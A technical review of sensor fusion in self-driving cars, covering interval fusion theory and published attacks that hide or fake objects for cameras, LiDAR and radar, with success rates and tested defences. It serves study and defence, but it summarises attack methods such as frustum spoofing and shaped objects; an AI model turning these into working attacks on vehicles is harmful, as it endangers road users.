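With three sensors, a car can take a majority vote. Slides from Mobileye give the example of three sensors that disagree about whether to brake hard. If each is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.03% when p is 1%. Unlike the rules for two sensors, a majority vote reduces both misses and false alarms. But it needs a yes-or-no question, because three systems that each give a slightly different position for the lane have no majority. For that case, the slides propose a scheme in which one system checks whether another's answer is valid and a third serves as the fallback.

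*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives an older solution for measured quantities such as distance and speed. Each sensor reports an interval instead of a single number, and a correct sensor's interval contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The algorithm therefore finds the smallest and largest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns everything between them, called the fusion interval. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that this interval contains the true value if no more than f sensors are wrong.

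Containing the true value is not much use if the interval is enormous. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (2014), restate Marzullo's limits on its width, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

- If f < ⌈n/3⌉, the fusion interval is no wider than the interval of some correct sensor.
- If f < ⌈n/2⌉, it is no wider than the interval of some sensor, which may be a corrupted one.
- If f ≥ ⌈n/2⌉, it can be arbitrarily wide.

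They add that in the last case the interval may not contain the true value. Under Rushby's proof, that can happen only if more than f sensors are wrong.

With two sensors, ⌈n/2⌉ is 1, so f must be 0 and the method can't limit the damage from even one bad sensor. With three, it can tolerate one bad sensor under the weaker guarantee. The stronger guarantee needs four, which matters if a faulty sensor might report an interval that is far too wide. Ivanov and colleagues assume this can't happen, because they fix the widths in advance from specifications and tests.

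Here is an example with three sensors and f = 1. The car ahead is 20 metres away.

| Sensor | Reading | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 20.0 ± 0.3 m | 19.7 to 20.3 m |
| Radar | 20.2 ± 0.5 m | 19.7 to 20.7 m |
| Camera | 22 ± 4 m | 18 to 26 m |

The points that lie in at least two intervals run from 19.7 to 20.7 metres. If an attacker shifts the LiDAR reading to 10 metres, its interval becomes 9.7 to 10.3 and overlaps neither of the others. The fusion interval stays at 19.7 to 20.7, and the software can reject the LiDAR reading because it lies outside that range. Averaging by precision did far worse in the earlier two-sensor example, where a similar attack moved the estimate to 10.03 metres.

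A subtler attacker shifts the LiDAR reading to 25.6 metres, giving an interval of 25.3 to 25.9. This falls inside the camera's wide interval, so the camera now overlaps with the radar near 20 metres and with the LiDAR near 25.6. The fusion interval has to cover both regions, so it runs from 19.7 to 25.9 metres. All three sensors' intervals overlap it, which leaves the software no grounds for rejecting any of them. The software can detect that the LiDAR and the radar can't both be right, but not which one is wrong. If the planner uses the midpoint, 22.8 metres, the car will brake late. Using the near end is safe in this case, but makes the car more cautious whenever the interval widens.

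The camera's imprecision helped this attacker, but attacking the camera would have achieved nothing here. The LiDAR and radar keep the fusion interval within 19.7 to 20.7 metres, however far the camera's interval moves. Ivanov and colleagues prove more generally that corrupting the least precise sensors does not worsen the worst case, while corrupting the most precise ones can. The most precise sensor for distance is usually the LiDAR, so it is the one most worth protecting.

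The fusion interval can also change abruptly when a reading changes slightly. In the same example, if the LiDAR reads 26.4 metres, its interval doesn't overlap the camera's, and the far end of the fusion interval is 20.7 metres. If it reads 26.2 metres, the two intervals just touch, and the far end jumps to 26 metres. Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the controls as a jolt, and describes an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier that changes smoothly. Their method would put the far end at 26 metres in both cases, so it is somewhat less precise.

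Ivanov and colleagues extend Marzullo's method mainly to defend against an attacker inside the vehicle's network. The attacker controls a sensor on a shared data line, reads the other sensors' measurements as they arrive, and then sends whatever false reading widens the fusion interval most without being rejected. Ivanov and colleagues make the most precise sensors transmit first, so that an attacker who controls one of them has to guess the other readings. They simulated a convoy of three ground robots with a target speed of 10 mph. Each robot had four speed sensors, and the attacker could control one at a time. The fusion interval rose above the 10.5 mph safety limit in 17.4% of runs when the least precise sensor transmitted first, and in none when the most precise sensor did.

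A roadside attacker with a laser doesn't have access to that data line, so the transmission order matters less for physical attacks. But they can see the road and may be able to estimate the true distance, which is much of what the internal attacker learns.

*Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a longer paper on the same method by Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, also uses past measurements and proves that this never widens the interval. Suppose the gap to the car ahead was between 19.7 and 20.7 metres a tenth of a second ago and can't change by more than a metre in that time. The gap must now be between 18.7 and 21.7 metres, which rules out most of the false region near 25.6 metres. A patient attacker could still push the limit outward by a metre every tenth of a second, so in this example past measurements delay the attack by about half a second.

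A more basic limitation of interval fusion for detecting phantom objects is that it combines measurements of a quantity that every sensor has measured, and a camera that detects nothing supplies no interval for the distance to a phantom. Marzullo notes that his method does not cover yes-or-no sensors, such as one that reports whether a door is open. The guarantee also requires each working sensor's interval to be wide enough to contain the true value. Ivanov and colleagues set their camera's interval by driving a robot in the open and recording the largest error, which is sensible but gives little indication of the camera's error on a foggy night. The proof needs only a limit on how many sensors are wrong, but a physical attack that corrupts several at once can exceed that limit.

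### Disagreement without an attacker

Cameras and LiDAR often disagree for ordinary reasons. At night, the LiDAR detects objects that the camera misses. Yahia and colleagues note that glossy car bodies can cause the same kind of LiDAR errors as glass and wet roads. The two sensors also sit in different places, so a LiDAR on the roof may detect a cyclist whom a hedge hides from a lower camera.

Calibration drift disrupts matching most for small objects. A one-degree heading error shifts the boxes by 17 pixels. At 40 metres, the back of a car is about 49 pixels wide, so the shifted boxes still have an IoU of 0.47 and the car stays matched. A pedestrian 0.7 metres wide fills only about 17 pixels, so the two boxes no longer overlap, and every pedestrian at that distance would be flagged as a conflict.

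Deniz and Koçyiğit made a rare measurement of how often a camera fails to confirm a real object. They checked whether SAM3, a general-purpose image model, outlined each of 134,565 objects that people had labelled in the nuScenes dataset, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. An outline counted if it overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.25.

| Object | Matched by any outline | Matched with the correct class |
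|---|---|---|
| Bus | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| Car | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Traffic cone | 85.8% | 72.1% |
| Pedestrian | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Construction vehicle | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| All ten classes | 87.5% | 84.2% |

Even without an attack, one real object in eight had no match. Requiring the correct class raised this to nearly one in six. SAM3 confused cones with barriers and construction vehicles with trucks, so a class mismatch is poor evidence of an attack. SAM3 was not trained on this dataset, and a specialised detector would probably do better. Some of the objects were also barely visible.

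Poor visibility and distance account for much of the problem. In a related test, Deniz and Koçyiğit counted how often their full system, which combines SAM3's outlines with LiDAR points, placed a box within 4 metres of a real object. It did so for 96% of objects that were within 15 metres and at least 80% visible, but for only 33% of those beyond 30 metres and at most 40% visible. An engineer could restrict the check to nearby objects in plain view, which removes most conflicts not caused by an attack but leaves less time to react to those that remain.

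### The cost of false alarms

The nuScenes figures work out at about 22 objects per frame. If one in eight has no match, an alarm triggered by every unmatched object would sound nearly three times per frame. Even one false alarm per 100,000 frames is a lot, because at 10 frames per second the alarm would sound about once every 2.8 hours, or five times a day in a robotaxi that drives for 14 hours. To get down to that level with 22 objects in view, the rate of innocent mismatches per object would have to fall by a factor of about 280,000.

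Attacks are also rare, which makes each alarm weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets one attack per 100,000 hours of driving and always detects it. It would also raise about 36,000 false alarms in that time. An operator who saw an alarm would be right to assume a fault or a reflection, and a car that braked hard at every alarm would create more danger than it prevented.

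Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by waiting for a conflict to persist. If one frame in 100 produces a random mismatch, three in a row happen by chance about once in a million frames, or once every 28 hours. Ivanov and colleagues suggest a similar rule, which treats a sensor as compromised only if it is wrong in more than a set number of recent measurements. In *Security of cyber-physical systems in the presence of transient sensor faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) developed a detection algorithm that distinguishes passing faults from attacks.

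Waiting removes flickering errors much better than lasting ones. A glass shopfront can cause LiDAR errors for as long as the car is beside it, and a miscalibrated camera is wrong in every frame. The car also may not have time to wait. At 60 km/h, it travels 5 metres in the 0.3 seconds that three frames last. Bhupathiraju and colleagues triggered emergency braking with a half-second projection, which a filter that waited a full second would have missed.

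## Does fusion stop an attack on one sensor?

A separate consistency check can at least raise an alarm. Feature-level fusion is meant to make the network itself rely on the LiDAR when an attack fools the camera, and vice versa. In experiments, this works fairly well against crude attacks but badly against attacks designed to defeat fusion.

### How one sensor corrupts the joint result

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, explain the weakness with a toy version of a fusion layer. In its simplest form, the layer combines a camera feature a and a LiDAR feature b into

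c = w₁a + w₂b

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂. If an attack changes a by some amount Δ, the fused feature changes by w₁Δ, however accurate the LiDAR is.

Suppose the camera feature has a weight of 0.2 and the LiDAR feature 0.8, and both equal 1 when a car is present, so the fused feature c is also 1. An attacker who pushes the camera feature down to −4 brings c to 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0. The fused feature no longer indicates a car, even though the LiDAR feature still does and has four times the weight. A weighted sum has no step that throws out implausible values, so a low weight only means that the attacker needs a larger change. Real networks stack many such layers, and the steps between them can dampen or amplify the change.

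Ordinary training does little to fix this. In normal driving data both sensors are right nearly all the time, so a network can score well without learning to ignore one of them.

Fusion designs differ in which sensor matters more. When Cheng and colleagues scrambled part of one sensor's data at a time, camera-LiDAR models lost much more accuracy from scrambled LiDAR data than from scrambled images. The team therefore attacked the camera to find out whether an attack on even the less important sensor could succeed.

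### Printed patches against camera-LiDAR models

The main results use mean average precision (mAP). For one class of object, such as "car", precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

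The team tested six fusion models and one camera-only model, BEVFormer, on recordings from nuScenes. Five of the fusion models use feature-level fusion, and the sixth, PointAugmenting, adds image features to the raw laser points. The attacker had white-box access and changed only the images.

In the first attack, a patch of 2 by 2.5 metres lies on the road 7 metres in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. The researchers designed it using the first half of the recording and tested it on the second half, by which time the surrounding traffic had changed. In the second attack, a patch one metre square sits on the back of the vehicle ahead, and the researchers measured that vehicle's average detection score. They counted a detection as valid if it scored at least 0.3.

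| Model | mAP without and with the road patch | Score of the patched vehicle without and with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
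| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The often-quoted fall from 0.824 to 0.353 is the result for one model. The road patch also hurt the other BEVFusion model but barely affected the remaining four. In the two models it hurt, the patch impaired detection of objects it didn't cover. For example, BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for pedestrians dropped from 0.990 to 0.242.

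Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion models use SwinTransformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, so a pattern on the road can alter the features of a pedestrian elsewhere in the image. Most of the resistant models use ResNet, which builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the team retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, the vulnerable parts of the image shrank mostly to the objects themselves. They therefore recommend ResNet, although they only mapped the retrained model's vulnerable regions and did not repeat the full attack on it. ResNet also does not stop the second attack, which pushed the patched vehicle's score below the 0.3 threshold in every model.

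Fusion gave a little protection compared with a camera alone. The patch on the vehicle cut its score by an average of 79% in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only model, but the LiDAR didn't help enough to keep the vehicle detectable. A LiDAR-only detector would presumably have lost nothing, since a flat print barely changes a point cloud. In normal driving, adding a camera to LiDAR raises BEVFusion-PKU's score on the full nuScenes benchmark from 0.649 to 0.679, but it also exposes the detector to attacks on the camera.

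Most of these results come from recorded data. For a physical test, the researchers printed the road patch and photographed it with three people standing where the pedestrians in a nuScenes scene had stood. They then swapped the photographs into the dataset but kept the original LiDAR data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. In the CARLA simulator, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184.

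The road patch has a short range. A larger version, 3 by 5 metres, cut mAP by 59 to 71% at distances of 7 to 9 metres but by less than 1% at 10 metres. That makes it a threat mainly at junctions and in slow traffic. A patch on a vehicle works from farther away. The one-metre version still cut mAP by 78% at 15 metres, though a half-metre one had little effect at that distance. The team did not test either attack on a complete driving system, partly because the open-source ones, such as Apollo, used late fusion instead.

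### False laser points against a fused detector

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) attacked MVX-Net by tampering with only the LiDAR data. MVX-Net is an older feature-level model that projects every laser point into the image and attaches the image features at that position to the point. Image features therefore reach the model through the laser points, which may explain why it could miss a car that was clear in the image.

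The attack adds a small cluster of false points above a car's roof so that the detector misses the car. On 100 cars from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, 20 false points hid 39% of the cars and 200 points hid 99%. Distant cars were easier to hide because they return fewer real points. Cars directly ahead, which a following vehicle most needs to detect, were also easier to hide.

This was a white-box attack on recorded data, with no laser. The team restricted it to what a laser could plausibly produce, with at most one false point per beam and a horizontal spread of less than 10 degrees. It would probably do much worse against newer LiDARs, because it relies on choosing each point's distance carefully, and their timing randomisation scatters false points by metres. The study didn't include a LiDAR-only detector for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the images gave any protection.

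### False points along the line of sight

The best evidence that fusion helps comes from *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which also describes one of the most damaging attacks on fusion. The paper first tests ordinary spoofing, in which the attacker uses up to 200 false points to imitate a car where the camera shows none. This often succeeded against LiDAR-only detectors at close range, but against three of the four fusion models in that test it generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, without any special defence. The fourth, EPNET, was already prone to false alarms, with nearly 40% of its detections wrong when no attack was under way.

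The attacker can get around this by placing the false points in line with a real vehicle, as seen from the camera. A pixel records direction but not distance, so the vehicle's outline in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. Any point in that region projects onto the vehicle in the image. A frustum attack places false points in this region, in front of or behind the vehicle, where they appear consistent with the image.

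In one of the team's examples, the real car was 25 metres away and returned 238 laser points. The researchers added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it. Frustum PointNet, a fusion model that reports one object per camera detection, moved the car to the false position. An overlap test would not have caught the error. If the camera's box fits the real car and the false detection is a car of the same size at 32 metres, the overlap ratio is (25/32)² ≈ 0.61, which would easily count as a match.

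The attack is black-box and needs only the approximate position of a real vehicle. Random clusters of false points worked about as well as points in the outline of a car. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on KITTI data against three LiDAR-only and four fusion models, varying the number of false points and their distance from the target. For nearly every target vehicle 15 to 40 metres away, the attacker could create at least one false object in all seven models. Fewer than 20 points were enough on average in almost all cases. At 35 metres, the attacker could also hide about half of the real vehicles from every model except EPNET.

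The "at least one" measure overstates the attacker's success, because an attacker on a real road could not try hundreds of combinations and keep the best. But the figures for LiDAR-only and fusion models are so close that fusion seems to have added very little protection here. The exceptions are modest. Frustum ConvNet resisted false objects somewhat better at 40 to 60 metres, and attacks on Frustum PointNet required more false points at middle distances.

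The team also tested three published defences against LiDAR spoofing. CARLO looks for laser points that seem to pass through a detected object, SVF scores each point based on the view from the front, and Shadow-Catcher examines the shadow an object leaves in the point cloud. Of the attacks that had worked without a defence, CARLO let through more than 99% on fusion models and 92 to 100% on LiDAR-only models. SVF, which the team tested on one LiDAR-only detector, let through 90%. Shadow-Catcher let through fewer, 58 to 91% on the fusion models, but it also rejected 64 to 97% of real objects, which makes it unusable for driving.

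Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild these defences because the inventors had not released their code. Their version of Shadow-Catcher did worse than the original paper had reported. They attribute the gap to the original tests, which used the true positions of objects instead of a detector's output and tuned the method on the test data. The comparison is fair as a test of the rebuilt versions, but the originals may perform differently.

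None of the three defences compares the camera's distance estimate with the LiDAR's. In the 25-metre example, a camera estimate based on the car's apparent height would be off by about 2.5 metres if the assumed height were 10% wrong. That error is much smaller than the 7-metre shift, so a distance check would probably have flagged the shift. A 2-metre shift would pass the check, and an attacker can build up a larger error in small steps.

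The team showed how such steps can mislead a tracker that rejects implausible jumps. On a simulated motorway, five frustum attacks within a second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up towards it. At a junction, the team tried to create ten false detections over two seconds. The detector reported eight and the tracker accepted them, producing a phantom vehicle that appeared to be about a second from hitting the self-driving car.

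They also tested Apollo, which uses late fusion, on data from a driving simulator. The false points made it brake to an emergency stop in the middle of the lane. The researchers had added the points to a recording and then replayed Apollo's commands, so the false points did not change as the car braked. Their hardware test used a VLP-16, the easily spoofed LiDAR from 2016, and both the LiDAR and the spoofing laser were stationary. The attack would be much harder against a moving car with a newer LiDAR, for the reasons Sato and colleagues found.

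### Cameras combined with radar

Radar works on an entirely different wavelength from a camera, which might seem to make a camera-radar system more resistant to an attack on one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested five such systems by altering nuScenes data for one sensor at a time, without using knowledge of the models' internals. Two of the systems (RADIANT and CRN) detect objects and three (RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN) estimate depth.

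Seven of the eight camera attacks blur the image. Three imitate dirt on the lens, and four imitate motion blur, which an attacker can cause by disturbing the camera's stabiliser with sound. The eighth imitates an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar attacks falsify distances, delete points or add ghost points.

The first of the study's four findings is that camera attacks harm both tasks, and stronger attacks do more harm. Vertical motion blur cut mAP by about 25% for both RADIANT (from 0.363 to 0.272) and CRN (from 0.473 to 0.354).

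Second, even moderate attacks can degrade fusion. The weakest vertical blur reduced RADIANT's mAP by 20%. For depth estimation, the paper reports that error rose by 251% under the weakest blur and about 391% under stronger ones, but those figures match only Cam&mmWave, the worst performer. The weakest blur raised average error by 48% in RC-PDA's better-known setting and by 104% in DORN.

Third, radar attacks harm depth estimation much less. Even the largest distance errors tested (200%, enough to triple a measured distance) raised the average depth error by only 13 to 21%. Deleting 70% of the radar points raised it by at most about 4%.

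The fourth is that radar attacks hardly affect object detection. The 200% distance errors cost RADIANT 4% of its mAP and CRN 8%. (Percentages are the safer comparison, because the models' unattacked scores differ between the camera and radar halves of the study.)

The researchers' explanation is that these systems rely mostly on cameras, with some help from radar. Radar points are sparse, and the software filters them heavily. In the detectors, the camera typically proposes objects first, and the software uses only radar points that fit one of those proposals. This blocks random ghost points well, but it might not block a ghost that an attacker places close to a real object, the radar counterpart of a frustum attack. The study did not test this.

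The camera results may also be worse than they look. The researchers altered images from only the front camera, one of six on nuScenes cars. RADIANT's score settled at about 0.27 under nearly every strong attack. If that score covers objects all around the car, a 25% loss could mean that the system missed nearly everything straight ahead. The study had no camera-only or radar-only baseline, so it can't show how much worse a single sensor would have done.

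### Training for a faulty sensor

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of multi-sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems. One remedy is to include bad sensor data in training, so that the network learns to cope without one of its inputs. A network that tolerates random noise may still fail under attack, because an attacker looks for the most harmful change. Cheng and colleagues note that an earlier study of fusion with one corrupted source (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) mainly used random noise.

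Adversarial training goes further by mixing attacked inputs into the training data. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) says that stronger adaptive attacks have broken most defences without a formal guarantee, but names adversarial training as an exception. However, it takes a lot of computation, and a network can still fail against kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

The camera-radar study outlines a more specific scheme. It would train on clean data, data with a corrupted camera, data with a corrupted radar, and data with one sensor missing. The system would have three routes to a prediction: camera only, mainly radar, and both together. For each training example, the software would measure the error L of each route and compute a target share of trust for route k:

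share of k = exp(−L_k/τ) / (sum of exp(−L/τ) over all three routes)

Here τ controls how sharply the shares favour the best route. Suppose the camera is corrupted and the errors are 2.0 for the camera route, 0.5 for the radar route and 1.0 for the route that uses both. With τ at 0.5, the shares are about 4%, 71% and 26%. A small network called a gate would learn to predict these shares from signals available on the road, such as each sensor's uncertainty and how far the two sensors disagree.

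This kind of gate makes the fusion layer more robust by adjusting its weights as conditions change. In the toy example at the start, cutting the camera's weight from 0.2 to 0.02 and raising the LiDAR's to 0.98 would give c = 0.02 × (−4) + 0.98 = 0.90 under the same attack, close to the correct value of 1. The gate could also set weights separately for each part of the scene, so that the car could still use the rest of the image if there were a patch in one corner.

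The researchers have proposed this but not tested it. The gate has to recognise the attacked sensor, which is difficult because that sensor can remain highly confident in a wrong result. An attacker who knows about the gate could also try to fool it directly. The researchers say that any test should include attacks absent from the training data and check whether the system relied less on the attacked sensor.

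### A guarantee with a small radius

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as the first for models with several kinds of input. They assume an attacker who knows the whole model and can change up to r₁ pixels in the camera image and up to r₂ pixels in the LiDAR depth image to any value.

The method deliberately withholds most of the data from the network. It keeps k₁ random pixels from the camera image and k₂ from the depth image, blanks out the rest, and runs the network on what remains. It does this 100 times with different random pixels and takes a majority vote. If each image has n pixels, the chance that a run contains no altered pixel is roughly

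q = (1 − k₁/n)^r₁ × (1 − k₂/n)^r₂

The attacker can influence only the other runs, a share of 1 − q. At worst, all of them switch from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 2(1 − q). If the lead is larger than that, the attack can't change the result.

In the road test, the network labelled each pixel as free road or not. Each image had 375 × 1,242 = 465,750 pixels, and each run kept 9,000 from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image. A lead can't exceed 100%, so the guarantee requires q to be at least one half. By the formula, it can therefore cover at most about 31 altered pixels in each image, or about 35 if the attacker alters only the camera image. The practical limits are lower, because 100 runs give only an estimate of the lead.

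A physical patch is far bigger than the attacks the guarantee covers. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 2 metres wide that runs from 7 to 9.5 metres ahead covers about 14,000 pixels.

The limit is somewhat better for the LiDAR. If only the depth image is attacked, the limit is about 320 pixels, because each run uses so few of them. That is more than the 200 false points that hid nearly every car from MVX-Net, but far fewer than the 6,000 that Sato and colleagues injected into an older LiDAR. Labelling road pixels is also easier than detecting objects, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

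The team's other test, recognising emotions from video and sound, gives a clearer comparison with earlier work. When the attacker could alter eight video frames and eight audio frames, the method guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the clips. An older certified defence for single inputs, which the team extended to handle two, guaranteed none. When the attacker could alter ten of each, the new method also guaranteed none.

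Running a network 100 times per frame means 1,000 runs a second for a camera at 10 frames per second. The engineer also has to choose how many pixels to keep from each sensor. Wang and colleagues found that it is better to keep fewer from the sensor the attacker can alter more, as long as accuracy without an attack does not fall, but the engineer has to guess which sensor that will be.

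## Can one attack fool the camera and the LiDAR together?

A consistency check cannot detect an attack that makes the camera and the LiDAR miss the same object or report the same false one. Researchers have tried this with single physical objects that affect both sensors, and with separate but matching false signals. The evidence that physical objects work is much stronger.

### Why shape affects both sensors

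An attacker could use stickers against the camera and spoofing lasers against the LiDAR at the same time, but would have to synchronise them. Cao and colleagues instead looked for one property that both sensors depend on, and chose shape. Bending an object's surface moves the points at which laser pulses hit it, and also changes the object's outline and shading in the camera image.

Their attack, MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion), begins with a digital model of an ordinary object such as a traffic cone, whose surface is a mesh of small flat faces. The software adds the object to a recorded camera image and to the matching point cloud, then runs both detectors. It calculates which small movements of the mesh's corners would lower the detectors' confidence, moves the corners slightly, and repeats until neither detector reports the object. In outline, it looks for the shape that minimises

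camera confidence + LiDAR confidence + λ × roughness

averaged over many positions and small rotations of the object. The averaging keeps the shape effective as the car approaches. The roughness term favours smooth surfaces, which are easier to print and look less odd, and λ sets how much that matters. In the main tests, no corner could move more than 2 centimetres in any of the three dimensions.

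These changes are small. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a one-metre cone 7 metres away is about 143 pixels tall, and 2 centimetres is about 3 pixels. Moving a surface by 2 centimetres shifts the LiDAR echo by about 0.13 nanoseconds. Random dents of similar average size fooled both detectors in only 8% of scenes, so a cone battered by traffic is unlikely to fool both.

### Recorded scenes and simulated driving

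Cao and colleagues tested four pairs of detectors, each combining one of two LiDAR models from Apollo with either Apollo's camera model or YOLO v3, a widely used image detector. For each type of object, they chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the detectors always found the normal version. They then placed the altered version 7 metres ahead, which they give as the braking distance at about 40 km/h, and counted the attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object.

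The altered cone and an altered bench succeeded in all 100 scenes. A child's toy car succeeded in 91 to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair, perhaps because the detectors had seen many cars in training. When the limit on each corner's movement was cut to 1 centimetre, the cone still succeeded in 93% of scenes, and at half a centimetre it succeeded in 76%. The success rate averaged more than 95% at distances from 5 to 35 metres.

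The attack was white-box, meaning the team had full access to the car's software. They also optimised objects separately for each scene, so an attacker would need data from the chosen road. The attack may still work without exact knowledge of the software, because toy cars designed for one pair of detectors fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time.

All four pairs used late fusion with fixed rules. Because both detectors missed the object, no such rule could have recovered it. The result is less informative about learned fusion, which might combine faint evidence from each sensor into a detection. Cao and colleagues left learned fusion for later work.

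They also ran Apollo in LGSVL, a driving simulator, on a single-lane road at 30 km/h. Apollo stopped for a normal cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100. Neither detector reported the altered cone in any frame, so the tracker had nothing to confirm. The runs used the same road and cone, with only small differences in the car's path and message timing, so they show that the failure is repeatable but not that it would happen on other roads.

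### What the physical tests covered

The team made two physical tests, and only the smaller one included a camera.

Early in the project, the researchers manually drove a car with a high-end LiDAR around a printed cube, 75 centimetres on each side, whose shape had been slightly altered. They ran the recordings through an older Apollo LiDAR model, which detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames and the altered cube in 1 of 108. This is good evidence that a real LiDAR registers such small changes in shape, but it doesn't show whether the cube would also fool a camera.

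The researchers then lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors on a model road in the laboratory. They used a phone camera, a VLP-16 LiDAR and a cone about 15 centimetres tall, and scaled up the LiDAR data to match a full-size road. The detectors found the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions, while the altered cone escaped both detectors at 18. The same altered cone escaped at 17 positions when the team used the older LiDAR detector, although that detector and the camera detector together found the normal cone at only 16.

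All 20 positions were within a 6-centimetre square about 45 centimetres from the sensors, because the detectors found the normal cone most reliably there. At full scale, that is 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, less than half the braking distance used in the main tests. The evidence that the cone stays hidden from both sensors at distances where the car could still stop therefore comes from digital scenes and simulation.

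### Smoothing and retraining

Cao and colleagues tried several existing defences. Four of them alter the sensor data before detection to try to remove the changes that matter to the attack: storing values less precisely, smoothing, JPEG compression, and rebuilding the image with a neural network. The best was median smoothing, which replaces each pixel or laser point with the median of its surroundings. It cut the cone's attack success rate from 100% to 66% without making the detectors miss normal cones. With all four methods, stronger processing eventually degraded the data so much that the detectors missed normal cones too.

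Even 66% is probably optimistic. Adaptive attacks had already beaten all four methods in other settings, and the team did not test one here.

They also retrained YOLO v3 with altered objects mixed into its training data. They couldn't do the same for Apollo's models because the training data was not public. But protecting one detector could be enough, because the attack fails if either detector reports the object. Retraining cut the attack's success rate with the altered bench to 69%, and the system still detected every normal bench.

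Adversarial training did worse, leaving the attack success rate at 95%. This method generates new attacks throughout training, which takes a lot of computation when each attack requires rendering an object for two sensors. The team limited each attack to two optimisation steps, and suspects that the resulting objects were too weak to teach the detector much. A fuller version of adversarial training might do better.

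### An attack on the camera, LiDAR and radar

Few published studies attack several sensors at once or test on real vehicles. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven attack fusion and 15 include real-world testing. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) did both in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, and also attacked radar.

One attack hides a car by placing small flat boards near it. A colour pattern on each board misleads the camera's detector. A metal surface reflects radar waves away from the approaching car, like a tilted mirror, so that the hidden car's echo falls below the radar's detection threshold. Lowering that threshold would cause false alarms from trees and lamp posts. The boards also add and block LiDAR points, and their positions largely determine whether the LiDAR detector fails. As in MSF-ADV, the attacker knows the software,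 chooses the road and optimises the attack beforehand.

The researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ with all three sensors towards a target car, from 30 metres away to 5. Two drones held two boards with a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre. In a separate test, the team disguised the boards as an advertisement and part of a roof sign and attached them to the target car. The table gives detection recall, the share of frames in which each system found the target car.

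| Condition | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | At least one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (343 frames) | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards held by drones (351 frames) | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| No attack, second test (161 frames) | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards attached to the car (138 frames) | 6% | 1% | 0% | At most about 7% |

Even under the most generous rule for detection, shown in the last column, the drone attack hid the car in 90% of frames. The result hardly changed at speeds between 8 and 32 km/h, or when another vehicle passed. The attack also tolerated errors of up to 15 centimetres in the boards' positions, more than the drones' average error.

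Detection improved as the car got closer, but perhaps too late to help. No sensor detected the target beyond 15 metres. At least one sensor detected it in 5% of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and in 24% between 10 and 5 metres. A tracker may ignore detections this scattered. If each frame has an independent 24% chance of a detection, a tracker that requires three detections in five frames would get them only about 9% of the time.

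To find out what a car would do, Zhu and colleagues fed the detections into Apollo's planning software. Without the attack, the car stopped 8 metres short of the target, but when attacked it hit the target in both scenes tested. These collisions were calculated and did not happen on a road, but the sensor results are physical. They therefore provide much stronger evidence that one attack can defeat several sensors at useful distances than the miniature cone did.

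The team proposed a defence that retrains the system to be less sensitive to objects at the positions the attack relies on. In tests on KITTI data, the attack still made the car disappear 50% of the time, down from 94%, and the defence did not reduce detection of cars when there was no attack. This is a bigger improvement than Cao and colleagues achieved, but against a different attack.

### A false object in both sensors

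A coordinated phantom attack must make both sensors report the same false object in the same place at the same time, whereas hiding an object requires both to miss it. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes projecting an infrared pattern for the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR data. It reports that a detector accepted 342 of 400 false objects (85.5%), including 176 of 200 vehicles and 166 of 200 pedestrians. The false objects were 20 to 40 metres ahead in KITTI scenes.

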